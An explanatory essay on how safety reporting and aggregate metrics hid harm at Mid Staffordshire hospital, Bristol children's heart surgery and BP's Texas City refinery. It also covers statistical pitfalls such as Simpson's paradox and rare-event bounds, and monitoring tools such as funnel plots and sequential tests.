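# Suppressed safety concerns and misleading aggregate metrics in organisational safety reporting

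## How safety reporting works, and how it failed at Mid Staffordshire

Safety reporting is how an organisation learns that its work is harming people or may soon harm them. Hospitals, airlines, chemical plants and technology companies all do it in some form. Staff report what they see, and the organisation tracks deaths, injuries, complaints and waiting times. Directors and regulators seldom watch the work themselves, so they learn about its safety almost entirely from staff reports and these figures. Both sources failed together at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands between 2005 and 2009, when patients were left unwashed and without water while the directors believed that the hospital was improving.

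### The reporting chain

Suppose a patient falls out of bed on a ward at night. If no nurse is nearby, the first sign may be a bruise in the morning, which a confused patient cannot explain. Once somebody notices the fall, somebody has to record it, usually on an incident form that goes to a line manager. The form is an internal report, which is an account of a harm or hazard that an employee gives the employer through its ordinary channels. Forms take time, and a nurse who heard nothing back about earlier ones has little reason to fill in another. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are even easier to leave out because there is no injury to explain, as when a porter catches a patient as she slips.

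A clerk or a computer then combines the form with others to produce an aggregate indicator, a single figure that summarises many events, people or sites. An example is a hospital's monthly number of falls per thousand patient-days. Patient-days are the denominator, the total by which a count of harms is divided to give a rate. The figure leaves out most of the detail, such as which ward the fall happened on, how bad the injury was and how many nurses were on duty. A falls rate is also a lagging indicator, which measures harm that has already happened. A leading indicator measures the conditions that precede harm, such as the share of night shifts with too few nurses.

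The figure goes up through committees to the board. People at each level choose what to pass on, and managers who think they have a problem under control may see no need to mention it. The directors may then act, ask for a plan, accept a reassuring explanation, or move on to the next item.

An employee who thinks the chain has failed can go around it. Whistleblowing means raising a concern about danger or wrongdoing outside the ordinary line of management, either through a special procedure or with an outside body. The nurse would be whistleblowing if she wrote to the hospital inspectorate about the falls. Retaliation is any penalty that an employer or colleagues impose on her for doing so, such as her manager putting her on permanent night shifts.

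Information can be lost from the reporting chain through a lie or something close to it, a mistake, or an incentive that nobody designed to deceive, and Stafford had examples of each. A manager may strike a damaging opinion out of a report, or a clerk may enter the wrong diagnosis. A time limit may be meant only to shorten patients' waits, but if nurses get into trouble when a patient is late, a few will start to write down earlier times.

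### What the directors watched

The Mid Staffordshire trust, the National Health Service (NHS) body that ran Stafford Hospital, had about 3,000 employees and a budget of £140 million. The main account of what happened on its wards is Robert Francis's *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010). Francis, a barrister, took oral evidence from 113 witnesses and heard from 966 members of the public.

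Much of the board's agenda concerned targets and money. The most important target was the national standard that patients should leave the accident and emergency department (A&E), for home or a ward, within four hours. Regional health authorities and the Department of Health demanded explanations for shortfalls, and managers passed the pressure on to staff. According to one doctor, nurses regularly left meetings in tears because managers had told them that breaches of the limit put their jobs at risk.

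The trust then faced a financial crisis in 2006/07 and sought £10 million in savings. It cut staff based on a risk assessment that Francis judged superficial. A new director of nursing, who arrived in December 2006, immediately saw that the trust needed to review its staffing. The review took until March 2008 and showed that the hospital had been short of nurses before the cuts began.

Outside bodies meanwhile gave the trust good marks. In October 2007 the Healthcare Commission, then the inspectorate for English hospitals, assessed it as "good to fair". In February 2008 Monitor, a separate regulator, granted it Foundation Trust status, which gives a hospital more financial freedom. Monitor looked mainly at finance and corporate governance and relied on other agencies for evidence about care. The trust's directors had signed a declaration that care was very good. The trust's chair, Toni Brisby,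 told the inquiry that the board had sought the status largely to force improvements in weak governance, but an outsider could reasonably have read the award as proof that the trust had already made them.

### What happened to patients

Most of the complaints Francis heard concerned basic nursing rather than botched operations. Of 33 cases in the oral evidence, 22 included serious concerns about help with the toilet. Staff left patients on commodes or in soiled sheets for long periods, and some families took the sheets home to wash. About half of the patients and families who testified described trouble with food and drink, such as meals that staff put out of reach and later took away untouched. Patients also fell while nobody was watching, including one who fell repeatedly until a fall was fatal.

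Two consultants covered A&E from October 2006 to March 2008; a later review recommended six. No nurse was free to triage patients (sort them by urgency), so the receptionists called one if somebody looked ill. The senior consultant told the inquiry that a person with chest pain could sit in the waiting room without the clinical staff knowing. The four-hour limit made some of these problems worse. One nurse described moving patients to a ward before they had received their antibiotics, knowing that the drugs might then be two or three hours late.

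### Where the information went

Over three and a quarter years, staff filed 515 incident forms about three wards, and 37 per cent of the forms mentioned too few staff. But the trust had no trend analysis until 2007 and did not notice the pattern until the Healthcare Commission found it. Several nurses told Francis that forms went into a "black hole". Some had the impression that managers did not want reports about staffing, and one matron reportedly answered that anyone with time to fill in a form did not need more staff. Reporting declined, at least in A&E, where a former manager described general apathy about it.

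Concerns that got past that stage were still far from the board, because the groups that dealt with clinical matters sat four steps below it. In March 2007 one senior group noted that a floor with 40 patients had three trained nurses, and that this was not enough. Three of the people responsible for clinical standards later agreed that the concern should have gone higher, but there is no sign that it did.

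The board received no reports on patients' complaints from 2003 to 2006, and afterwards it saw only broad themes, not individual accounts. Staff often investigated complaints about their own wards, and in one case the investigator was the manager whose attitude the family had complained about. In May 2007, after a review of complaints and incident reports, the board concluded that it could see no obvious issues with emergency care. Board members were shocked when they heard bereaved relatives speak at a meeting, and Francis thought they would have been less shocked if they had seen the complaint letters.

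Francis rejected a campaign group's charge that the board was duplicitous and found that all its members had acted in good faith. But he concluded that, below board level, a senior employee's instinct had been to suppress a consultant's adverse opinion about a patient's death. The consultant had written a report for the coroner on a young man who died after A&E sent him home with a ruptured spleen, and it stated that a proper assessment might have prevented the death. The trust's solicitor asked the consultant to change the report, citing the family's distress and bad publicity, and the coroner never received the adverse opinion. The solicitor denied any intention to hide it.

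### The mortality ratio

One aggregate indicator did point to trouble. The hospital standardised mortality ratio compares the deaths in a hospital with the deaths that national data would predict for similar patients:

ratio = 100 × observed deaths ÷ expected deaths

A research unit at Imperial College London calculates the hospital standardised mortality ratio from hospital records. The unit takes the groups of diagnoses that account for 80 per cent of deaths nationally, works out how often patients in each group die, and adjusts for age, sex, other illnesses, deprivation and whether the admission was an emergency. A hospital with exactly the expected number of deaths scores 100. In 2006/07 Mid Staffordshire had 870 deaths against an expected 683, a score of 127.

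A guide published in April 2007 had already put the trust's mortality ratio at 127 for the previous year. The directors blamed this on coding, the translation of medical notes into standard diagnostic codes. If clerks fail to record a patient's other illnesses, the patient appears healthier than they are, so the expected number of deaths falls and the ratio rises even though care is no worse. The explanation was plausible. Brian Jarman, who headed the Imperial unit, told the inquiry that hospitals attribute more than half of all mortality alerts to data problems, and are sometimes right. One consultant had heard that an audit at Stafford found about a quarter of patients wrongly coded. University of Birmingham researchers, in a study the regional health authority paid for, also questioned the method.

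But coding could not fully explain the high death rates. Crude death rates, which are not adjusted for how ill patients are and so depend less on coding, were also high. An elderly population can raise a crude rate, but Stafford's rates were high in both age bands that the Healthcare Commission examined. In 2007/08, 3.5 per cent of emergency patients aged 18 to 74 died, compared with 2.3 per cent nationally. Among those aged 75 and over, 16.0 per cent died, compared with 11.9 per cent nationally. There had also been separate alerts for particular conditions. David Shahian and Sharon-Lise Normand, two experts from outside Britain whom Francis consulted, thought it unlikely that coding explained everything and irresponsible not to investigate further. The trust set up a group in July 2007 to look for a clinical cause. The group found none, but doctors at the hospital did not routinely meet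 to review deaths.

The Healthcare Commission, unhappy with the trust's answers, opened an investigation in April 2008 and published a damning report in March 2009. Newspapers then converted the ratio into a number of deaths, reporting 400 to 1,200 "excess" or "unnecessary" deaths. The Commission had published no such number, and had removed a figure of 800 from a draft for fear of misleading people. Jarman's tables show 492 more deaths than expected over the three years to 2007/08, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 391 to 595, and 1,197 more over twelve years. The ends of the newspaper range are close to 391 and 1,197, but that may be chance, and Jarman did not know how anyone had arrived at the range.

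Subtracting expected deaths from actual deaths does not give the number of people whom better care would have saved. "Expected" deaths are a national average for patients with certain recorded characteristics, so the excess includes the effects of coding errors and unrecorded illness as well as bad care. The figure can also understate avoidable deaths, since a hospital that scores 100 may still have them if the average hospital does. Jarman himself held that only the case notes could show whether a particular death was avoidable. Francis decided against reading them all. About 1,000 emergency patients died each year, often with no post-mortem, and in many cases no expert could say whether poor nursing had contributed.

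The harm is still not in doubt. Shahian and Normand pointed out that the whole range of estimates lay well above zero, and Francis concluded that the statistics called for close scrutiny of care but could not support any count of deaths. His caution was not widely shared. In February 2013, *First, do no harm*, an article by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, still referred to failings that had resulted in up to 1,200 deaths.

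The ratio then fell to 89.6 for 2008/09, which was better than average. The next published guide placed the trust among the top 14 in the country for patient safety while witnesses were still describing their relatives' treatment to the inquiry. The new chief executive, Antony Sumara, suggested that coding had improved, that the hospital no longer treated strokes or heart attacks, and that emergency care was better, but he said he had no evidence for any of these explanations.

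### The staff who complained

The trust had a whistleblowing policy and gave every employee a card that explained it. The human resources director could recall only ten cases in six years, some of which were not really whistleblowing.

In July 2005 a nurse and a healthcare support worker used the policy to report poor care and aggressive management on Ward 3. An outside investigator upheld much of what they alleged, including that staff left dressings unchanged and that nobody took charge of the ward. She delivered her report in August 2005 and received a letter of thanks. Francis found no evidence that the board saw the report or that anyone acted on it effectively. Its conclusions closely matched those the Healthcare Commission reached more than three years later.

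The best-known case involves Helene Donnelly, an A&E nurse whom the 2010 report leaves unnamed. In October 2007 she told a senior nurse that several patients had passed the four-hour limit. By her account, the senior nurse told her to lie about it. She refused and made a formal complaint, adding that two ward sisters routinely pressed staff to enter false times and bullied those who refused. She admitted that she had herself taken five or ten minutes off the recorded time when a patient was only waiting for a porter. A second nurse supported her account. The trust suspended the sisters, but its investigator found no case to answer on the main allegation, accepting that the senior nurse's remark had probably been flippant.

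Both sisters returned to A&E. A matron told the inquiry that managers brought them back because performance on the target was slipping, but the chief operating officer denied this. Donnelly said that the sisters' friends were hostile to her, that she feared for her physical safety, and that the trust did not explain to her what it had decided. She left. Francis found her a convincing witness and thought the investigator's conclusion was generous to the sisters. He was more troubled that evidence of habitual falsification had not led to a general audit of the records. The chief operating officer said the matter had not stuck in her mind as very important. The board questioned breaches of the target closely but did not discuss the matter.

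The first inquiry's terms did not allow it to investigate the regulators and health authorities around the trust. A second inquiry, also led by Francis, investigated them and took evidence from more than 250 witnesses. It reported in February 2013 and made 290 recommendations. In the accompanying *Press Statement*, Francis described a system that had ignored warning signs and put corporate self-interest and cost control ahead of patients.

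Two questions remain, and both apply outside hospitals too. The first is why the figures did not show the directors at Stafford the harm, when they had waiting times, budgets, ratings, complaint totals and a mortality ratio that they explained away. The second is why the knowledge of the nurses and doctors who saw the harm every day did not change the outcome, even though they had filled in forms, written papers and, in a few cases, risked their jobs.

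## How averages and rates hide harm

Some of the records at Stafford were false, such as the waiting times that nurses altered. But a summary figure can mislead even when every record behind it is accurate, because adding up many cases discards the differences between them. A hospital's overall rate of harm can fall in a year when care becomes more dangerous for every group of patients.

### When the mix of cases changes

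Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year and sorts them into low-risk and high-risk cases.

| | Year 1 cases | Year 1 harms | Year 1 rate | Year 2 cases | Year 2 harms | Year 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 5,000 | 50 | 1.0% | 9,000 | 135 | 1.5% |
| High-risk | 5,000 | 250 | 5.0% | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% | 10,000 | 205 | 2.05% |

The overall rate fell by almost a third, yet low-risk and high-risk patients were both more likely to come to harm in year 2. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two groups' rates, and the weights changed. High-risk patients made up half of the total in year 1 and only a tenth in year 2:

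year 1: 0.5 × 1.0% + 0.5 × 5.0% = 3.0%

year 2: 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 7.0% = 2.05%

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It can happen without anyone intending it. If a hospital starts sending its hardest cases elsewhere, or opens a clinic for minor procedures, its overall rate can fall while its care gets worse.

The simplest remedy is to split the figure by group (disaggregation), as the table does. The bottom row is unlikely to reassure a director who has also seen the two rows above it.

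Risk adjustment keeps a single figure but removes the effect of the patient mix. At year 1's rates, year 2's patients would have suffered 90 harms in the low-risk group and 50 in the high-risk group, or 140 in all. They actually suffered 205. On the scale used for the hospital standardised mortality ratio, that is a score of 146 (100 × 205 ÷ 140), up from 100 the year before. Hospitals usually adjust patient by patient because, as the statistician Woodall points out, heart patients of very different ages and conditions do not face the same risk.

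Adjustment works only for characteristics that staff have recorded in the same way everywhere. David Spiegelhalter called this challenging to achieve in his *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2025), evidence to a public inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital. Spiegelhalter is a Cambridge statistician who has worked on several such inquiries. Disaggregation leaves fewer cases in each group, so each group's rate varies more by chance.

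### Large denominators and composite scores

A rate also falls when its denominator grows with people who were never in much danger. The total recordable incident rate, the most common safety figure among American employers, is an example:

rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A work injury is recordable if it needs more than first aid, causes loss of consciousness, or leads to days off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. The recordable injury rate is the number of these injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about how much a hundred full-time employees work in a year.

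Suppose a builder's 1,000 site workers suffer 40 recordable injuries in a year, a rate of 4.0 per 100 workers. If the company then moves 1,000 lawyers, accountants and designers onto its own payroll and none of them is injured, the rate drops to 2.0, even though the building sites are exactly as dangerous as before. For this reason, *Reporting variables makes comparisons difficult*, an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN, advises against comparing a company that outsources its office work with one that does not. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) publishes rates for individual workplaces, but its *Establishment Specific Injury and Illness Data* warns against calling those with the highest rates the most dangerous.

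Very large denominators can make serious harm look negligible. If a service injures somebody once in every 100,000 uses, its rate of harm is 0.001 per cent. At 50 million uses a day, which is quite possible for an online service, that rate means 500 injuries a day.

An organisation can guard against dilution by publishing the count beside the rate, limiting the denominator to people who face the danger, and reporting the figure for the worst-affected group. These measures have limits, since counts rise as an organisation grows, and the worst figure among fifty small groups may be due to chance.

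A composite score, which combines several indicators into one mark or colour, allows good results in one area to cancel bad results in another. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes how demands for efficiency and less bureaucracy pushed regulators towards targeting their inspections by risk. Composite scores give them a way to choose the targets. Suppose an inspectorate scores a hospital out of 100 in ten areas. Nine areas, including record-keeping and catering, score 92, and the operating theatres score 12. The average is 84, so if green starts at 80, the hospital is rated green despite the low score for its operating theatres.

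The inspectorate can prevent this by setting limits that good results elsewhere cannot offset. It could refuse a green light to any hospital with an area below 50, or investigate after a single event of certain kinds, regardless of the hospital's other figures. The NHS keeps a list of "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, and Spiegelhalter suggested that monitoring systems include them alongside more common outcomes. However, the more limits there are, the more often a good hospital will break one by chance.

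### Rare events

A record with no harm in it can be surprisingly weak evidence of safety. Suppose that every use of a product carries the same unknown probability of harm, p, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance of getting through n uses without any harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still plausible, set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

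n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is about 3/n after n trials without harm.

If testers try a product 10,000 times and nobody is harmed, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million uses, that would be 30,000 harms. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. To lower that upper limit to one harm per million uses, the testers would need three million trials without harm. Even then, the limit applies only if the trials resemble real use, and they may not, because testers may be too careful to do the things that injure customers.

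Figures based on a handful of harms are almost as uncertain. A company with two recordable injuries in 400,000 hours, about a year's work for 200 people, has a rate of 1.0. If injuries happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, and the 95 per cent interval for the company's underlying rate runs from about 0.12, which is very safe, to 3.6, which is fairly dangerous. At 3.6 the company would expect about seven injuries in those hours but would have two or fewer 2.5 per cent of the time, and at 0.12 it would have two or more 2.5 per cent of the time.

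### How much of an injury rate is chance

Clients nevertheless use the recordable rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to assess their managers, often to two decimal places. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, tested whether the rate is precise enough for that. (TRIR is the total recordable incident rate.)

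One imaginary company has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours of work, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours. Another has 24 injuries in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The second rate is little more than half the first, but their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap. If the two companies were equally safe, the smaller one would still have at least seven of the 31 injuries about 13 per cent of the time. Reporting a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place would take about 300 million hours, or a year's work by 150,000 people.

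The researchers then analysed real records from ten construction organisations, which gave monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. They fitted a model to each organisation's history and tested how well it predicted later rates. They concluded that the rate is "96-98% random", that reasonable predictions need at least 100 months of data, and that variation in the rate is not associated with deaths.

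The theoretical part is sound and needs no special data, but the second part is weaker. "96-98% random" means that the best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials. A model based on little besides past injury rates may fail because injuries are random or because it lacks information about the work, such as how much of it took place on roofs. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a real connection between the two could be hard to detect.

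The reported size of the dataset also looks wrong. The paper gives it as 3.26 trillion hours, which over 15 years would take about 109 million full-time employees, or around two-thirds of the American workforce. Ten companies cannot have employed that many people. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues repeat the figure in the peer-reviewed version, *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021). They also invite other researchers to test the conclusions, but no one seems to have published a reply.

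One remedy is to publish the rate with its confidence interval and give little weight to month-to-month changes. Another is to measure something that happens more often than injury. *Moving Beyond TRIR* (2023) proposes checking whether controls are in place wherever workers face high-energy hazards, such as a fall from a height or a live cable. A site can make many of these checks in a week, which gives it enough data to detect a real change.

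### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

Small numbers also gave doctors at the Bristol Royal Infirmary a reason not to act on their own results. The hospital performed open-heart surgery on a few dozen babies a year, and from 1988 the death rate among those under one year old was usually far above the national figure. The first three Bristol rates below come from the unit's annual reports and the last two from tables the hospital prepared.

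| Year | Bristol death rate, under-1s | UK figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 26.5% | 21.8% |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% (1984–87) |
| 1989/90 | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 1990 | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% (1990) |

The doctors knew these figures, and they also knew that one year's results might mean little. That was a fair point about 1988, when 11 of 29 babies died, according to the Bristol Inquiry. A unit with the national death rate would lose that many or more about 4 per cent of the time. But in 1989/90, 15 of 40 died. The two periods together had 26 deaths, where the national rates would predict 14, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times.

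The doctors combined their data over several years. By 1989 the combined figures showed consistently poor results, according to the Bristol Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns*. James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons, attributed these results to a small number of complex procedures.

Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at the hospital in September 1988. He soon noticed that operations took longer than those he had seen at the Brompton Hospital, and children spent more time on the heart-lung machine. In August 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, the senior manager, that the death rate for babies was among the highest in the country. The letter was mainly about the hospital's application for trust status, and Roylance replied only on that subject. Bolsin said Wisheart then rebuked him at a meeting for taking the matter to outsiders, but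 Wisheart told the inquiry that the meeting never happened.

Bolsin then raised his concerns with professors, managers and government doctors. Cedric Prys-Roberts, the professor of anaesthesia, advised him to keep records, and in 1992 Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, began to tabulate the results for 233 children. They found worrying death rates for three heart defects. They withdrew one of their comparisons when they learned it contained an error. *Rigging the Death Rate*, in the London Review of Books, recounts that the surgeons' supporters called the work a "secret audit". In July 1994 Bolsin gave an envelope of data to Peter Doyle, a doctor at the Department of Health, who was in a taxi to the station. Doyle filed it without looking at the figures, but wrote to the hospital to ask what it was doing about the problem.

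Norman Halliday, medical secretary of the national group that oversaw specialist centres, treated neither a complaint about the Bristol unit nor its death rates as enough to act on. In 1986 he heard that a Welsh professor had criticised the unit's quality, but he said he could not pursue it because there was no supporting evidence. In 1992 he received the unit's death rates. He told the Bristol Inquiry that figures in isolation were of no particular value, and that it would have been different if somebody had told him they showed a problem.

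On 11 January 1995 nine doctors met to decide whether the other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, should operate the next day on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. They agreed that there was no clinical reason to stop. Only Bolsin dissented, on wider grounds. Joshua died after the operation. Roylance then commissioned an outside review, and the hospital agreed to send urgent complex cases elsewhere until a new surgeon arrived.

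The Bristol Inquiry, a public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy, took evidence from 577 witnesses. Its *Final Report Summary* (2001) states that 30 to 35 more babies died at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. It also states that the death rate was roughly double the rate elsewhere in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, and that the mix of cases did not explain the difference. Bristol was "awash with data", but no outside body was responsible for examining it. The national group thought that the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were examining it, and the College thought that the group or the hospital was.

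The inquiry commissioned its own analysis to estimate excess deaths, so the estimate did not depend on Bolsin's figures. The statisticians' account, *Commissioned Analysis of Surgical Performance Using Routine Data*, describes the sources for that analysis as mediocre in quality but reasonably consistent in their results. As at Stafford, the estimate does not identify which children would otherwise have lived.

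### Funnel plots and cumulative monitoring

A funnel plot compares hospitals' death rates while allowing for their size. Each hospital is a dot, with its death rate on the vertical axis and its number of operations on the horizontal axis. *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004) defines the horizontal axis more generally, as a measure of how precise the rate is. Control limits above and below the average mark the range that chance would normally produce. They narrow as the number of operations grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If the average death rate is 20 per cent, the 95 per cent limits are about 8 and 32 per cent for a unit with 40 operations, and about 16 and 24 per cent for a unit with 400. A death rate of 30 per cent is therefore within the limits for the smaller unit but well above them for the larger one.

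Control limits come from charts that the American engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. Shewhart distinguished common-cause variation, which a process produces in normal operation, from special-cause variation, which has a specific cause that someone should look for. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (2001), an article in *The Lancet*, applied his method to the Bristol deaths and to those of patients of Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner (GP) who murdered more than 200 people. Bristol stood out in such comparisons, and Spiegelhalter described "clear water" between it and the other centres.

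A funnel plot still covers a fixed period, so a unit that deteriorates in February may not stand out until the year's figures appear. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) note that rare adverse events call for cumulative monitoring instead of a routine annual review. The *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2024) recommends the simplest version, a running total of actual deaths minus expected deaths, because it is easy to understand. If a baby with a 20 per cent risk dies, the total rises by 0.8, and if the baby survives, it falls by 0.2. At an average unit, the line fluctuates around zero. A steady climb suggests trouble, but the line can also climb by chance, so the people monitoring it need a rule for when to act.

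The sequential probability ratio test provides such a rule. It compares two hypotheses: that the unit's results are average, and that the odds of death are some multiple of the average, such as double. Each operation changes the score according to which hypothesis predicted the outcome better. For a patient whose normal risk of death is p, and with doubled odds as the alternative, the changes are:

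death: add ln(2 ÷ (1 + p))

survival: subtract ln(1 + p)

When the risk of death is 20 per cent, a death adds 0.51 to the score and a survival subtracts 0.18. When the risk is 5 per cent, a death adds 0.64, so unexpected deaths count for more. The alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold, and a threshold of 4.6 corresponds to an error rate of about 1 per cent. The 69 Bristol operations of 1988 and 1989/90, scored at the national death rates, give a total of about 5.4, which is above that threshold. This rough total is unfair to the surgeons because it starts in a bad year and does not account for the mix of operations.

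A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can use the same scores, but its total cannot fall below zero. Without that rule, a unit could build up credit over several good years, and a later decline would take longer to trigger the alarm.

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a risk-adjusted test to data on babies who had surgery at Bristol from 1984 to 1995. With reasonable thresholds, the test could have raised an alarm once the national surgical register for 1991 came out. That was well before Joshua Loveday's operation, and most of the excess deaths the inquiry counted from 1991 to 1995 may still have been preventable. The same test raised no alarm about a team of heart surgeons in London whose results were normal. For Shipman, the alarm came in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

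The researchers chose their thresholds in hindsight, knowing how each case ended. An alarm might not have changed much at Bristol, where doctors had already seen that their death rate was well above the national one. But a formal threshold would at least have made it harder to dismiss the high rate by saying the numbers were small, because the calculation already allows for small numbers.

### The cost of false alarms

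Lowering a chart's threshold makes it more sensitive but also produces more false alarms. Spiegelhalter cited a pilot system that would have signalled for 12 GPs, including Shipman, between 1993 and 1998. The other 11 may have worked in retirement communities and signed many death certificates because they helped elderly patients stay at home until they died. Some GPs had higher patient death rates than Shipman.

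The number of units being monitored also matters. The neonatal unit at the Countess of Chester Hospital recorded between one and three deaths a year from 2010 to 2014, and eight in 2015. Spiegelhalter calculated that the probability of eight or more deaths was 0.8 per cent if nothing had changed. That would normally be enough for an alert, but the UK has about 150 neonatal units, so chance alone would produce roughly one such result every year.

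Two national systems covered the Countess of Chester Hospital, and neither gave a useful warning. One was an annual audit that marked a unit red if its death rate was more than 10 per cent above average. It marked the hospital red for 2015, but it did the same to about 30 per cent of all units, and the results did not appear until 2017. The hospital inspectorate ran the other, which looked only for clear outliers because a lower threshold would have produced too many signals. It did not flag the hospital's neonatal deaths.

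Each false alarm takes up staff time and may put a good doctor under suspicion. Repeated false alarms also lead managers to expect an innocent explanation, such as the coding errors that the Stafford directors blamed. Choosing the threshold by the number of false alarms it will cause across all the hospitals can limit the damage. Imperial College London did this for its own hospital monitoring, according to a case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research.

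Matching the response to the strength of the signal also helps. Spiegelhalter explained that, by convention, a result with a probability below 2.5 per cent triggers an alert, and one below 0.1 per cent triggers an alarm. He recommended that managers decide in advance what happens at each level, starting with a quick check of what caused the signal. In his 2024 statement he added that a unit should not decide for itself whether to respond, because experience has shown that units can deceive themselves considerably about emerging problems.

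## Measuring the wrong danger, and bending numbers to meet targets

Funnel plots and cumulative charts help only if they plot a measure of the danger that matters. A company can count its injuries accurately, allow properly for chance, and still learn nothing about the risk that its plant will explode. A sound measure can also become misleading once managers tie money or jobs to it, because staff then have a reason to manipulate the number, which is often easier than making the work safer.

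### Injuries and explosions

Engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns slips, falls, dropped objects and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and hazardous releases at industrial plants. Gloves, handrails and driving rules help prevent the first kind of accident, but preventing an explosion takes pipe inspections, working alarms and correctly sized relief valves.

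Suppose a refinery's 2,000 workers put in 4 million hours a year and suffer 40 recordable injuries, a rate of 2.0 per 200,000 hours. Suppose it also has an explosion once every 30 years on average. In a typical year there is no explosion, so the risk of one adds nothing to the injury rate. If corroded pipes raise that risk to one explosion every ten years, next year's rate will probably still be 2.0. If a ladder safety campaign then halves the ordinary injuries, the rate will fall to 1.0 even though an explosion has become three times as likely.

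A low rate can also do harm by reassuring people. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who wrote widely on industrial accidents, described companies whose good injury figures had given them "a feeling of complacency".

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit that made petrol components. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed into a drum whose vent stack, a 1950s design, opened straight into the air. Temporary trailers stood as close as 121 feet to the drum. According to Insurance Journal (2012), contractors had just returned to them from a lunch celebrating the site's injury record. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed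 15 contractors in and around the trailers and injured another 180 people.

The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies. At the CSB's urging, BP set up and paid for the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, the former secretary of state James Baker. The panel examined safety at all five of BP's American refineries, but its job did not include finding the root causes of the explosion, as the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* points out.

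In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the visiting head of BP's refining business that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Yet the site had three serious accidents that year. In March a furnace pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. An inspector had wanted that pipe examined. In May a contractor fell to his death inside a tower. In September hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally.

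The refinery also had figures on process safety, including losses of containment, which are escapes of oil, gas or chemicals from pipes and tanks. The containment and inspection figures below come from the Baker Panel, and the figures for completed tasks come from CSB.

| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Process-safety tasks completed | 95% | not given | 79% |
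| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

The backlog of inspections shrank after 2002, although the refinery did not count the same equipment every year. The other two measures got clearly worse. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager told colleagues that Texas City accounted for more than 90 per cent of the money BP's refineries had lost to process accidents so far that year.

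Staff were worried too. In late 2004 the refinery's top manager commissioned the Telos Group, a consultancy, to find out the "brutal facts". Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. It reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and found that some workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts". Telos suggested that managers might have had this focus because an injury counted against whoever was in charge when it happened, whereas the consequences of skipped maintenance might not appear until someone else was in charge.

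The manager accepted the findings. But on 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, he summarised them in a message to the site's supervisors and added that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". Two days earlier, the refinery's own safety plan had included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

The best evidence that the injury rate affected decisions comes from BP's vice president for health and safety in refining, who said that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates were improving. The rate also affected pay. In 2003 and 2004 it was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme, where safety counted for 10 per cent and controlling costs for 50 per cent. Executives raised the site's bonus scores for 2004 despite the three deaths.

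Reports lost detail on their way to London, as they had on their way to the board at Stafford. Staff combined the refineries' figures, and the annual report to BP's chief executive for 2004 cited "real advancements" in safety without mentioning the three accidents at Texas City.

BP had reason to know that traditional measures such as days away from work were not a good guide to process safety. Three of its senior process safety engineers said so in a 2004 article on the lessons of three accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. One of the engineers was the process safety manager at Texas City.

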